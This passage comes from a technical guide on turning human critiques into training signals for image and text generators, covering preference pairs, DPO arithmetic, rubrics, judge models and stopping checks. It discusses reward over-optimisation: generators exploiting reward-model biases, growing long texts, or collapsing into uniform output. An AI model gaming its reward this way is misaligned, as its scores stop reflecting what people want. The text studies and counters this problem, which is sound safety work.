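Zhao and colleagues call the result somewhat surprising and don't explain it. One possible reason is that GPT-4o already had the picture and the request, so its assessment added no evidence, and any mistake in the assessment could carry over into the instructions. The instructions also had to be very short (two or three suggestions of at most eight words each), which left little room for the content of a long assessment. LLaVA-Critic's training in evaluation may have helped it detect faults that GPT-4o missed, or its comments may simply have led to edits that reward models score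 highly. Whatever the cause, an extra round of writing helps only if it adds new information. A comment from the person who made the request adds information because no model has access to what that person had in mind.

About 60% of the edited pictures scored higher than the originals on ImageReward. Zhao and colleagues kept the other pairs but marked the original as preferred. This is sensible when the edit has failed, but harmful when the edit is right and the reward model is wrong. If reward models erred as often on the funfair as on Guo and colleagues' requests for unattractive pictures, ImageReward would reverse about a quarter of the correct pairs and HPSv3 would reverse most of them.

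RPO's results are also hard to interpret because only reward models scored the retrained generators. After Diffusion-DPO on 100,000 voted pairs, the older generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 0.28 on ImageReward. Adding another 100,000 voted pairs raised this to 0.36, while adding 100,000 edited pairs instead raised it to 0.44. The two additions led to nearly the same PickScore. The edited pairs helped the larger model SDXL very little, and its PickScore fell slightly. If ImageReward also labelled the training pairs, some of its higher scores would be circular.

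### The funfair comment as a preference pair

For the funfair, a model might turn the comment into instructions to make the sky overcast, fade and peel the paint, and shutter the ticket booth. An editor applies these to the golden-hour picture. The person who commented compares the two versions and confirms that the edit is closer to what they meant. The two pictures then form a preference pair for the request, with the edited picture as preferred and the golden-hour picture as rejected.

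Suppose that partway through training, the generator is about 7.4 times as likely as its frozen copy to produce the edited picture, and 0.37 times as likely to produce the original. The logarithms of these ratios are +2 and −1. With β at 0.1, the DPO calculation is

margin = 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3

loss = −log sigmoid(0.3) ≈ 0.55

The loss was 0.69 at the start, when both log-ratios were zero, so training has moved the right way. (For real pictures, Diffusion-DPO works with denoising errors, which are on another scale. Zhao and colleagues set β at 5,000.)

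If a reward model had reversed the pair, the same generator would have a margin of −0.3 and a loss of about 0.85. DPO would also adjust the generator more strongly, with a weight of 0.57 instead of the 0.43 for the correctly ordered pair. A mislabelled pair therefore has the most effect on a generator that has begun to get the request right.

The loss can also fall without making the edited picture more likely. Log-ratios of −1 for the edit and −4 for the original give the same margin of 0.3, but the generator is only 0.37 times as likely to produce the edited picture as before training. The lost probability has gone to pictures outside the pair, which nobody has judged. This is a particular risk with edits, since the generator may hardly ever make the edited picture on its own. Adding the imitation loss from the previous route helps, because that loss falls only when the edited picture becomes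 more likely.

For prose, comparing a revision with its original has the further advantage of concentrating training on what differs. A language model writes from left to right, so all the words before the first change have the same probability in both versions and cancel out. But the pair doesn't include the reason for the change, so if the editor made the sky overcast and also happened to move the Ferris wheel to the left, training treats both changes as improvements.

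### When the reviser misreads the critique

A reviser can misread a critique just as the generator misread the request. An image editor might respond to "nobody has been here for months" by adding ivy to the wheel, a low mist and a soft shaft of light. The light is cooler and the place looks deserted, but the picture is now a romantic ruin. Using it as the preferred image in a training pair would teach the generator to make more pictures like it.

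This is likely to happen because image-editing models are often tuned the same way as image generators. When Guo and colleagues had two tuned generators redraw unattractive pictures, the results scored as more attractive. A judge model may not catch the mistake either, since it can check the edit against every word of the comment and still miss what the person meant.

Asking the critic which version is closer to what they meant catches revisions that made things worse. It doesn't show whether the reviser used the critique, because many revisions improve the work in other ways. A fuller check needs a control:

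1. For each critique, make one revision with the critique and another with only a general instruction to improve the work.
2. Show the critic both revisions next to the original, unlabelled and in random order.
3. For each revision, ask whether it fixed the fault they described, and separately whether it is closer to what they meant.
4. Train only on revisions that get a yes to both questions.
5. Compare how often the two kinds of revision fixed the fault.

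In Scheurer and colleagues' study, the rates were 49.6% with the comment and 30.8% without it. With 100 critiques, the margin of error on such a difference is about 13 points, so a 19-point gap would be detectable. If the gap is near zero, the critiques aren't affecting the revisions, and a model trained on the pairs will learn only general polish.

The answers also help locate the problem. If a revision fixed the fault but isn't closer to what the critic meant, either the reviser damaged something else or the critique was incomplete, and a second comment from the critic should show which. If the revision is closer but the fault remains, the original and the revision still form a valid preference pair, but training on them doesn't teach the model to fix that fault.

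When the critic isn't available, someone who hasn't read the critique can compare the two versions and write down what changed. A description like "colder and more run-down" matches the funfair comment, but if they write "mistier and more romantic", the pair should be discarded.

Producing more revisions helps less than one might expect. If each revision had an independent 50% chance of fixing the fault, at least one of five would succeed 97% of the time. But when Scheurer and colleagues selected from five revisions, their success rate rose only to 57%. Either the model chose badly or it repeated the same mistake in all five, which seems likely when it had misunderstood the comment.

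Judging work and repairing it are also separate skills. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to comment on another model's answers to maths problems, and rewarded them based on whether the revised answer was correct. The comments became more useful for revision, but the models remained poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the reward, they either left wrong answers alone or prompted changes to right ones. Training the models to judge answers first, and only then rewarding successful revisions, gave better results.

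The same test is easy to apply to creative work, even though creative work usually has no correct answer as maths does. The batch should include a few works that the person has already accepted, and "nothing to change" should be an allowed response. People who must find a fault usually will, and Scheurer and colleagues' annotators had to name a shortcoming every time.

### Predict the critic's marks

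Developers can also use critiques without a reviser by training a reward model to predict the marks that people make on a picture, as *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* describes. Three annotators scored and marked each of about 18,000 pictures. The researchers averaged the scores and the marked regions, and labeled a word in the request as misrepresented if at least two annotators had flagged it.

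The reward model takes a picture and its request. It returns one map of implausible regions, another of regions that don't match the request, four scores, and a copy of the request with a tag on each misrepresented word. Its training loss is a weighted sum:

loss = a · L_map + b · L_score + c · L_words

L_map and L_score are the average squared differences from the annotators' maps and scores, and L_words is the negative log-probability of the correctly tagged request. The coefficients a, b and c weight the three terms.

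The table gives the correlation between the reward model's predictions and the annotators' judgements on new pictures, where 1 would be perfect.

| Prediction | Implausible or badly made | Doesn't match the request |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Map of regions | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The reward model was much better at finding poor execution than at finding departures from the request, including misreadings. It found only 34% of the words that annotators had flagged, and 61% of the words it flagged were correct. The researchers suspect that mismatched regions are harder to define. If the picture leaves out something requested, annotators have no obvious place to click. A missing quality like desolation is even harder to mark, because it is missing from the whole picture.

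The researchers combined the annotations by majority vote, which may add to this weakness. If only one annotator in three notices that a picture isn't desolate, the flag is discarded. The annotators also hadn't written the requests. Most of the pictures were photorealistic by design, so the data contain relatively little about other styles.

One clear advantage of separate scores over a single score is that developers can change the balance between them without collecting new data. Suppose the golden-hour picture scores 0.9 for plausibility, 0.3 for matching the request and 0.9 for aesthetics, and the grey picture scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4. With equal weights, both average 0.70. If the match to the request counts double, the golden picture falls to 0.60 and the grey one rises to 0.75. Unfortunately, the reward model predicts the match to the request, which needs the extra weight, less accurately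 than the other three scores.

The researchers used the predicted scores to filter training pictures for a different generator, Muse. They used the maps only to choose regions for Muse to repaint, and left it to future work to train a generator directly on the maps. The repainted pictures could still be used for training, since a picture and its repainted version form a preference pair that differs in one region.

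*ImageDoctor* (2025) describes a later model that first locates possible flaws and then reasons about them in words. In one example, it correctly detects that a picture doesn't show someone drinking lemonade and making phone calls. A picture either shows these actions or doesn't, so the example gives little evidence of how well the model judges mood.

### Write the critique into a rubric

A critique can also become criteria for a judge model. The funfair comment might give three:

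- Is the sky overcast, with no direct sunlight?
- Do the rides look weathered and out of use?
- Is the place free of any sign of recent visitors?

A judge model answers these questions for each new picture, and the share of yes answers becomes the reward. An empty golden-hour scene would score one out of three, and the desolate snapshot would score three. Unlike a preference pair, a rubric lists the features that matter, and it can be applied to any picture the generator makes for this request. Like the comment, it should be used only for that request.

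The romantic ruin also gets three out of three. According to the formula for the best generator under a drift penalty, two pictures with the same score keep the same odds relative to each other. If, before training, the generator was 20 times as likely to make the ruin as the snapshot, it still is afterwards, although both have become more likely relative to the golden-hour picture. Training therefore leaves the generator's existing bias in place between pictures that the rubric scores equally.

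The remedy is another critique. Shown the ruin, the person might say that it looks like somewhere people would go to take photographs. This suggests a fourth criterion, whether the image looks like an ordinary snapshot of no particular merit. The snapshot now scores 1 and the ruin 0.75. With β at 0.1, this difference of 0.25 multiplies the odds of the snapshot over the ruin by exp(2.5), about 12, but the ruin is still 1.6 times as likely. The weight of a criterion can matter as much as its wording. If the new criterion counts double, the difference becomes 0.4 and the factor about 55, which makes the snapshot nearly three times as likely as the ruin.

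In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a judge model to train a generator of Chinese greetings for occasions such as the Spring Festival. Their general rubric for quality gave 30% each to language and creativity, 15% each to emotional resonance and cultural appropriateness, and 10% to richness of content. The judge followed written principles and labelled each greeting good or bad. A second model tried to write bad greetings that the judge would accept. When the judge made a mistake, a third model diagnosed the error and wrote advice for the judge, such as paying more attention to emotional flatness. Human critiques could supply the same kind of advice, although no humans wrote critiques for this study.

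They compared this judge model with a conventional reward model, trained on 7,896 preference pairs that a group of AI models had labelled. Human experts rated 95.0% of the greetings for common occasions as excellent after training with the judge model, and 94.6% after training with the reward model. For less common occasions, such as buying a new car, the figures were 92.4% and 91.2%. These gaps are tiny, though Wei and colleagues call the judge model's results demonstrably superior. If each trained model wrote 500 greetings for each type of occasion, as the rounding of the figures suggests, the difference is two greetings for common occasions and six for less common ones.

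The judge model did have a practical advantage, because it worked without first training the generator on good examples, a step the reward model needed. However, the judge was lenient, and a lenient judge stops distinguishing between works once most of them pass. On a test set labelled by how often users had clicked on or copied each greeting, it accepted 98% of the popular greetings, but about a fifth of everything it accepted was unpopular.

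### Judges that reason before they score

Written reasons seem likely to help a model judge style, because they let it analyse the request before giving a score. The best-known evidence comes from *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tests this kind of judgement with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, from poems and stories to advertisements. The researchers removed texts with serious errors or clear departures from the prompt. Expert annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality, and a pair qualified if at least two of three agreed on the better text.

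Four conventional reward models, which return only a score, picked the better text 52.7% of the time on average. Fourteen general-purpose language models, given only the two texts and instructions for choosing, averaged 53.9%. Reward models that write out their reasoning first were right 81.8% of the time, and Ying and colleagues suggest that judging subjective quality may require such reasoning.

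The 81.8% is the result of one model in one language. The table shows all three of the reward models that reasoned before choosing.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |

They average about 65%. The first and third models are about the same size and both reason before choosing, but their scores differ by more than 20 points, so something other than reasoning must account for most of the gap. Among the general-purpose models, those built for reasoning had no advantage. OpenAI's o3 got 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, a model without special reasoning training, got 68.7%.

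The averages also call for caution. One of the four conventional reward models specialises in mathematics, so its poor results on poems are unsurprising. Its English results are also almost identical to those of a much larger reward model in nearly every genre, which suggests a mistake in the data. Differences between genres may be mostly due to chance where there were few examples. For instance, the scores for Chinese poetry are nearly all multiples of one eleventh, as they would be if there were only 11 pairs.

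The benchmark didn't involve retraining any generator, and it tested general creative quality rather than what a particular person wanted. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge better. For now, written reasoning is worth trying, mainly because people can read the reasons and spot mistaken ones. Before using a judge model for training, developers should test it on pairs that the critics have labelled, including bleak pictures that are right and pretty ones that are wrong.

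### Use the text directly

In prose, a critique often concerns a few particular words, and training can target those words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, describe a method that does this. A model matches each part of a critique to the passage it refers to. Every token in a praised passage gets a reward of +1 (a token is a word or part of a word), every token in a criticised passage gets −1, and the rest get 0. In its simplest form, training then raises

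Σ δ_t · log π( y_t | x, y_<t )

where δ_t is the reward for token y_t, and y_<t stands for the tokens before it.

Suppose the paragraph about the closed funfair describes a padlocked gate and then ends with a sentence explaining that all joy fades. The critique reads: "Stop at the padlock. The last sentence tells me what I had already felt." The tokens about the padlock get +1 and the tokens in the last sentence get −1, so training makes the explanation less likely and leaves the rest of the paragraph mostly unchanged. A single score for the paragraph would not have shown which sentence was at fault.

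People can't critique every paragraph a generator writes during training, so Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to write an assessment of each new text and mark its good and bad passages. The reward model's training examples came from GPT-4o, not people. They then trained the generator with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, and added a penalty for drift.

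In practice, the blame spreads beyond the criticised words. Reinforcement learning judges each token partly by the rewards that follow it, since an early choice can lead to a later fault. In the simplified formula that Wang and colleagues analyse, a token's total is

A_t = δ_t + 0.95 · δ_(t+1) + 0.95² · δ_(t+2) + …

If a criticised passage has three tokens and every other token is labelled zero, the passage's first token gets about −2.85, and an uncriticised token ten places earlier still gets about −1.71. In the actual method, a learned estimate of the expected reward partly offsets this. The equal labels are also crude because a criticised 20-token sentence gets ten times the total penalty of a two-token cliché, however bad the cliché is.

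Wang and colleagues tested the method on summarizing the posts that Scheurer and colleagues had used, as well as on programming and question answering, but not on creative writing. They measured how much the summaries overlapped with human-written ones. On ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share, their method scored 0.291. PPO with a single score for each summary reached 0.262, the revise-and-imitate method 0.259 and DPO 0.224. Such comparisons of several methods on the same task are rare, but overlap with a reference is a poor measure for fiction, where two good endings may have few words in common.

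Labelling more of the text made the results worse. When the researchers used labels for individual tokens instead of selected passages, the share of tokens that received a reward rose from about 30% to about 70%. Many of the rewarded tokens were words such as "the" and "of", and ROUGE-L fell to 0.196. A critic who marks only the two sentences that bother them may therefore provide better training data than one who rates every line.

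The reward model missed most of the tokens that GPT-4o had labelled as bad, finding 43% of them for summaries and 22% for general questions. Of the tokens it marked as bad for general questions, GPT-4o had labelled only 46% as bad. Marking a good token as bad is worse than missing a bad one, because it trains the generator to avoid words that were fine. Wang and colleagues report higher agreement with human annotations, at 82% to 94% depending on the task.

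Even a correct −1 doesn't show what to write instead. A complaint about slow pace or a cheerful tone is harder to handle because it applies to the whole text rather than to any single passage.

Self-distillation avoids both problems by using the same model as teacher and pupil. The teacher receives the request, the first attempt and the critique, while the pupil receives only the request. Training then moves the pupil's probability for each next word towards the teacher's. Suppose that after "The rides were", the pupil gives "glittering" a probability of 0.6 and "shut" 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.5. The log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the pupil's is about −2.5 for "glittering" and +1.6 for "shut", so training makes "glittering" less likely and "shut" more likely, with the size of each ratio setting the strength of the adjustment. A comment about the whole text can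 affect the probability of every word, so nobody has to mark where the fault is.

Self-distillation depends on how the model responds to the critique. If it responds to "nobody has been here for months" by adding ivy and mist, the pupil learns to add them too. If the model can't produce the right work even when given the critique, the pupil can't learn it from the teacher. Someone should therefore read a sample of the teacher's output before training begins and ask the same two questions as for any other revision.

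Every route discards part of the critique, so developers should store together the request, the original, the critic's exact words or marks, the revision, and the critic's verdict on the revision. If a reviser turns out to have misunderstood a comment, developers can then convert the comment again with a better model or by another route, without asking the critic again.

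## Running the training without overshooting

After turning the critiques into a reward model or a judge model, the developer has to decide how long to train the generator against it. The score usually keeps rising as training continues. People's opinion of the work may rise with it at first, then level off or fall, and training past that point is called over-optimisation.

### What overshooting looks like

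Suppose critics looked at funfair pictures whose light ranged from golden to mildly overcast, and kept saying that it was too warm. Cooler light was always better within that range, and no critic complained that a picture was too cold, because the generator had never made a cold one. The reward model may therefore learn that cooler is better without limit. Training then takes the generator past grey daylight to a dark blue scene that looks underwater, and the reward model gives it the highest score yet.

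Biases in the reward model can also push every picture towards the same style. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore favours purple, and ImageReward favours overexposed areas. In prose, the bias is often towards length. In *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), when a language model was trained only on a reward for good writing, its texts grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average and it followed instructions less well than before.

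Variety can fall even when the scores are right. For the best generator under a drift penalty with weight β, a difference in score multiplies the odds between two works by exp(difference / β). Suppose a picture of a shuttered ticket booth and one of an empty carousel are equally likely at first, and score 0.80 and 0.78. The booth becomes 1.2 times as likely as the carousel if β is 0.1, but about 55 times as likely if β is 0.005. With the weaker penalty, the generator picks the booth over the carousel nearly every time because of a difference no critic would care about.

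Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025), in *SMART*, deliberately overshot when tuning a small piano music generator. Their reward was an existing model's prediction of how much people would enjoy a ten-second clip. They trained the generator for 200 steps with a drift penalty, and 14 listeners, all computer science researchers, then rated its clips about 1.2 points higher out of 10 than the original's. The tuned generator wrote more notes, left fewer pauses and varied the loudness more.

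The researchers then trained for 1,000 steps, once with the same penalty and once with none. Predicted enjoyment rose further. But when they averaged the notes of 1,000 pieces, distinct patterns appeared, which means the pieces had become more alike. The listening test covered only the 200-step version, so we don't know whether people would have enjoyed the later clips less.

The reward already looked doubtful after the moderate run, because many of the clips scored higher than recordings by professional pianists. Switching to a different sampled piano could also raise the average score for the same music from about 5.3 to 6.6, so the score depended heavily on sound quality that the generator could not control.

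### Short stories with a model in place of the expert

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tests how much expert feedback it takes to avoid this. The generator, a small language model called Qwen3-8B, wrote 1,000-word stories on topics of one to five words. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, stood in for the human expert. It wrote a detailed assessment of each story, then scored it from 0 to 100. Ye and Benton instructed it to dislike clichés, explicit philosophising and overwrought prose.

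Training directly on Opus's scores raised the average by 39 points, but took on the order of 100,000 assessments. Further training made the stories all alike, so Ye and Benton chose by hand when to stop. This happened even though the scores came directly from Opus, the expert, so a better reward model would not have prevented it.

They then had a second copy of Qwen3-8B judge the stories and tried several methods of teaching it Opus's standards. The table shows how much of the 39-point gain each method recovered, according to Opus.

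| How the judge learned | Expert assessments | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Opus's grading instructions only | None, apart from checks on progress | 8% |
| Rubrics, rewritten during training | About 3,000 in total | Up to 35% |
| Example assessments for each topic | About 5,000 in total | About 35% |
| Fine-tuning on full assessments, large version | 20,000, then 10,000 per refresh | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on full assessments, smallest version | 3,000, then 1,500 per refresh | About 80% |
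| Fine-tuning on written feedback without scores | 3,000, then 1,500 per refresh | About 80% |

The uncorrected judge therefore gained only about 3 points before Opus's scores began to fall. Rubrics gained up to 14 points with about a fiftieth of the assessments that direct training used, but nearly all the improvement came before the first rewrite. After that, the judge gave almost every story close to full marks, and new rubrics didn't fix this.

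Fine-tuning worked much better. For the version without scores, Ye and Benton showed the judge a story together with Opus's written feedback and had it write its own assessment. They discarded assessments that mentioned the feedback, then trained the judge to write the rest from the story alone. This worked as well as copying Opus's full assessments, which is encouraging for human critics, who may find it easier to say what is wrong with a story than to decide whether it deserves 61 or 64. (Opus wasn't very consistent either. Its repeated scores for one story typically varied by 4 or 5 points.)

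A judge trained only on scores had as much data as the large fine-tuned version, but training over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every refresh. Ye and Benton conclude that full written feedback is important. They may be right, but this judge also gave its score without writing an assessment first, which could also explain the result. A judge that learned only from scores but wrote out its reasons before scoring would have been a useful control.

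On a second task, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for research experiments, fine-tuning again recovered the full gain, but rubrics recovered about 35%, no better than the 39% with the uncorrected judge. Rubrics may therefore add less when the judge is already fairly good.

All of this evidence comes from AI models, with Opus as both teacher and evaluator, so human readers might not see a 39-point improvement in the stories. The topics were also so short that there was hardly any aesthetic intent to misread. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice and trained the story generator without a drift penalty, which may have made over-optimisation start sooner.

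### Why a fixed judge goes stale

As training changes the generator, its work becomes less like the work the judge learned from and moves towards whatever the judge overrates.

Ye and Benton kept the judge from each round of feedback and used it to train a fresh copy of the original generator. All the judges agreed with Opus about equally well on stories close to the original generator's, but after several hundred training steps, the later judges agreed with Opus more than the first did. The judges from the second and third rounds recovered the full 39 points, while the first, which had learned only from the original generator's stories, did not.

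A test on the original generator's work therefore can't show which judge will stay reliable as training continues. The experiment also suggests that developers can improve results by restarting from the original generator with the updated judge after collecting new critiques. This takes more computing but no more of the critics' time. It also removes faults the generator learned in the earlier run, which is important because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

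It would be convenient to predict trouble from the judge's agreement with the expert. For one small training step, Ye and Benton estimate the change in the expert's average score as

change ≈ η · average of ( R · A )

where η is the step size, R is the expert's score for a story, and A is how far the judge's score for it lies above the judge's average for that topic. If the two tend to rise together, training on the judge's scores should raise the expert's. In practice the estimates were far too optimistic, and nearly always predicted a rise even while the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suspect sudden failures, such as incoherence or excessive length. The expert still has to look at new work.

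### The loop and its stopping check

Here is the procedure for rubrics, with the settings that Ye and Benton used for stories:

1. Have the current generator write new stories, including 16 for each of 50 test topics.
2. Collect the expert's written assessments and scores, and add them to a store.
3. Write a rubric from ten of the assessments. Then measure how well a judge using this rubric agrees with the expert on the 800 test stories.
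4. Repeat step 3 until there are 20 rubrics, and combine the three that agree best.
5. Train the generator for 50 steps. The judge assesses each story six times, and the average is its reward.
6. As the stopping check, have the expert score 100 new stories, and compare the average with the one from the previous check. Add these assessments to the store.
7. If the average has fallen by a standard deviation or more, stop and return to step 1. Otherwise, return to step 5.

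With a fine-tuned judge, step 3 becomes fine-tuning on the stored assessments, and step 4 is skipped. These judges lasted longer, so Ye and Benton refreshed them every 500 or 800 steps for stories instead of waiting for a fall.

In the rubric and example experiments, sending the expert the stories on which the judge wavered, or on which the two disagreed most, led to no better agreement than sending a random selection.

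The threshold in step 7 needs care. If the scores of individual stories have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 100 stories is uncertain by about 1 point, and the difference between two such averages by about 1.4. Stopping at a fall of 1.4 points would give a false alarm about one time in six, which would require some extra feedback. Waiting for a fall of 10 points would allow a lot of damage.

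Comparing each check only with the previous one can also miss a slow decline, in which every drop is too small to count. It is safer to compare with the best checkpoint so far as well, and to save that checkpoint so training can resume from it.

Human critics may also become stricter or more lenient over several weeks, which could be mistaken for a change in the generator. To avoid this, they can compare old and new work for the same request, unlabelled and in random order, and choose whichever is closer to the request. If the generator hasn't changed, the new work should win between 40 and 60 of 100 comparisons about 95% of the time, so fewer than 40 wins is a good reason to stop training.

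### What the loop would cost with people

Reading a 1,000-word story takes about four minutes, so ten minutes is a reasonable assumption for reading one and writing a useful critique. At that rate, the 3,000 initial critiques for the smallest fine-tuned judge would take

3,000 × 10 minutes = 30,000 minutes = 500 hours

or about twelve and a half weeks of full-time work for one person. Each refresh of 1,500 critiques would add 250 hours. The reported saving of about 20 times suggests a total of roughly 7,500 assessments, which would mean three refreshes and 1,250 hours. Direct training on an expert's scores would take about 25,000 hours if it needed 150,000 assessments, the number that the 50-fold saving from rubrics implies.

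Apple's designers marked 181 screens in under four hours, and their feedback improved a generator of app designs. But Apple's reward model could already score designs, and the study covered only one round of feedback, so it doesn't show how long the improvement would last under further training.

Collecting fewer critiques for the story judge may not work. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned it on a small number of assessments, its agreement with Opus fell below the untrained judge's and recovered only with more data and repeated passes over that data.

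Rubrics are more realistic for one expert. Ten critiques take less than two hours, and most of the 3,000 assessments in the rubric experiment were used to choose between rubrics and check progress. Without the search over 20 rubrics, an expert would need about 67 hours to read and score stories for ten checks in a 500-step run. Checks take much less time for work that people can judge at a glance, such as app screens.

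Alternatively, a strong language model can write most of the assessments, while the human critic writes the rubric and carries out the stopping checks. This works only to the extent that the model's assessments match the critic's, which the critic can test on a few dozen works before training starts.

### Safeguards compared

Fresh feedback is the most direct protection, but developers have others that take less of the critics' time.

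| Safeguard | What it does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Drift penalty | Keeps the generator close to its starting behaviour | Holds back right and wrong changes alike |
| Refreshed feedback | Adapts the guidance to the generator's new work | Can't rescue a reward model that never learned the taste |
| Separate rewards | Stop polish from making up for ignoring the request | Cover only requirements that a model can check |
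| Relative rewards | Cancel biases that apply whatever the request | Need a reward model that recognises the wanted style |
| Variety check | Detects work that is becoming alike | Doesn't detect a varied set of misreadings |

#### When the drift penalty isn't enough

The blog article *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes an experiment in which the writer Gwern trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write folk tunes in text notation. Between November 2019 and January 2020, he spent more than 40 hours comparing pairs of tunes and recorded 7,429 votes. He did about 23 rounds of training and rating, so the reward model regularly received votes on the generator's new tunes.

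Training still kept collapsing into tunes that repeated one note or bar to the end. Gwern had weakened the drift penalty at first because it seemed to prevent any exploration. Strengthening it again didn't prevent the collapse, but replaced the gradual decline with a long steady stretch followed by a sudden failure. He stopped the last run before the expected collapse and compared its tunes blind with those of the ordinary model. The tuned model won 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%, which is slightly worse than chance but within the margin of error.

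The likely cause is that the reward model never learned Gwern's taste well enough to be worth following. He points out that the two tunes in each pair were completely different, so a vote gave little indication of which difference mattered. OpenAI's earlier experiments with the same software had compared continuations of the same opening. Scripts also rated about 18,000 more pairs automatically because at least one tune was broken or repetitive, and he suspects that these pairs taught the reward model more about notation errors than about music.

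This is one person's experiment with an old model and votes instead of critiques, but it shows why a developer should test the reward model before adding safeguards. If the reward model can't predict the critic's choices on new pairs, a drift penalty can only slow training in a poor direction. In the piano experiment, variety also fell in the 1,000-step run that kept the penalty, so a penalty doesn't make long training safe even when a short run has gone well.

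#### Refreshing the comments

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested refreshed feedback using language models as critics instead of humans. The critic comments on a draft, the generator (again Qwen3-8B) revises it, and DPO then trains the generator to prefer the revision. A larger judge model rewards each comment based on whether it identifies a real weakness, whether the generator acts on it, and whether the intended aspect improves.

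On WritingBench, a test of many kinds of writing from finance to literature, the generator's score rose from 72.33 to 75.96 when the researchers trained the commenting model once. It rose to 76.72 when they instead alternated between training the commenting model and the generator for three rounds. Three students compared the two versions' responses to 50 requests without knowing which version wrote which. By majority vote, they preferred the alternating version for 36 requests, the other version for 5, and neither for 8, with no majority on the remaining one.

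However, the alternating version's generator also trained on revisions of its own latest drafts in every round, while the comparison model trained on one large batch from the start. Some of the improvement may come from fresh drafts instead of fresh comments. Another test gives better evidence that comments need to suit the generator. Training on comments from a model adapted to this generator gained 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 and 2.29 for comments from models adapted to two smaller generators.

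This method refreshes the advice, but the larger judge model stayed the same throughout, so a long enough run could still over-optimise against that judge. The main results measure quality and not variety, so they don't show whether the texts became more alike.

#### Separate rewards for style and for the request

A single score lets a work make up for ignoring the request by being attractive. Liao and colleagues prevent this by using two models. A reward model trained on 200,000 human choices scores the writing, and a language model checks whether the text meets every stated requirement, such as a word limit. For each request, the generator writes n texts. Every text that breaks a requirement then loses at least

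δ = ( n · r_v + n · γ − S ) / ( n − k )

points, where k is the number of texts that break a requirement, r_v is the highest score among them, S is the sum of all n scores, and γ is how far below the average they must end up.

Suppose three texts score 7, 8 and 4, and the one with 8 is over the word limit. With γ at 1, its deduction is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. The adjusted scores are 7, 4 and 4, with an average of 5. Training encourages texts above the average and discourages those below, so only the first text is encouraged. Averaging the two rewards doesn't guarantee that a text that breaks the rules will be discouraged, because a very good one can stay above the average.

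With the writing reward alone, the share of a test's simple instructions that a 32-billion-parameter model followed fell from 83.4% to 80.4%. It rose to 84.0% with the average of the two rewards and to 86.7% with the deduction. AI judges also scored the writing highest with the deduction. In human comparisons on 200 tasks, the new method won 45.5% of the time against the writing reward alone and 33.5% against the average, with ties and losses making up the rest. (The 72.75% win rate in the paper's abstract matches neither figure.)

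For the funfair, the rubric from the person's comment could serve as the checker, with a general aesthetic score as the other reward. A golden-hour picture would then always count as worse than average, however pretty it was. But the method skips any group in which every picture fails. With groups of eight, it would skip about 27% of groups for a generator that succeeds 3 times in 20, and 92% for one that succeeds once in 100. The checker also has to be accurate, and "desolate" is much harder to check than a word limit.

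#### Rewarding the difference

Shen and colleagues address the reward model's biases by scoring each picture twice:

relative reward = r(wanted words + request, y) − r(unwanted words + request, y)

When the goal is more realistic pictures, for example, the wanted words describe a realistic photograph and the unwanted words describe a computer rendering. A general bias toward red tones or smooth skin raises both scores, so it largely cancels out.

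The earlier funfair check shows how a relative reward can reverse a wrong ranking. In one of the invented cases, the reward model scored the grey picture 3 points below the golden-hour one for a plain request and 1 point below it for the desolate one. If the reward is the score for the desolate request minus the score for the plain one, the grey picture wins by −1 − (−3) = 2 points. If the word "desolate" doesn't affect the reward model's scores, both margins are −3 and the two pictures get the same relative reward.

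Shen and colleagues trained Flux Dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. Trained annotators rated pictures for 500 requests, and the share of pictures rated excellent for realism rose from 8.2% to 38.9%, although the average HPSv2.1 score did not change. DanceGRPO, an existing method that trains directly on the score, raised the score but lowered the share to 5.3%. The new method also changes which denoising steps the training covers, but with that change alone the share was only 5.9%, so the relative reward probably accounts for most of the improvement.

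The method works less well for styles that the reward model rarely met in training. For cyberpunk, the pictures developed grid-like artefacts, and most human ratings were similar to the original generator's. Using one pair of words for every request would also create a new house style, since a generator trained to make everything more realistic may do so even when someone asks for a cartoon. To correct misreadings, the wanted and unwanted words should come from each request or its critiques.

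#### Checking variety

None of these rewards directly values variety, so someone has to measure it during training. A simple way is to make 20 works for one request and sort them into groups that share the same basic idea. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares in each group, then

effective number of ideas = 1 / ( p₁² + p₂² + … )

Four equally common ideas give a value of 4. If one grows to 85% and the other three shrink to 5% each, the value falls to about 1.4, even though all four still appear.

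The count can also fall because the correction worked. If a generator used to answer the desolate request with three kinds of sunny picture and one grey one, a successful correction should remove the sunny ones. The developer should therefore count only works that the critic accepts, and compare the result with the same count for the original generator. The original generator may need to make extra works so that both counts use the same number of accepted ones.

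The critics can do this sorting at every stopping check, since they are already looking at new work. If quality holds steady but the number of ideas falls, more critiques of single works probably won't help, because each work may be fine on its own. The developer can instead go back to an earlier checkpoint and strengthen the drift penalty, or train for fewer steps.

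## Testing whether the correction reaches unrated work

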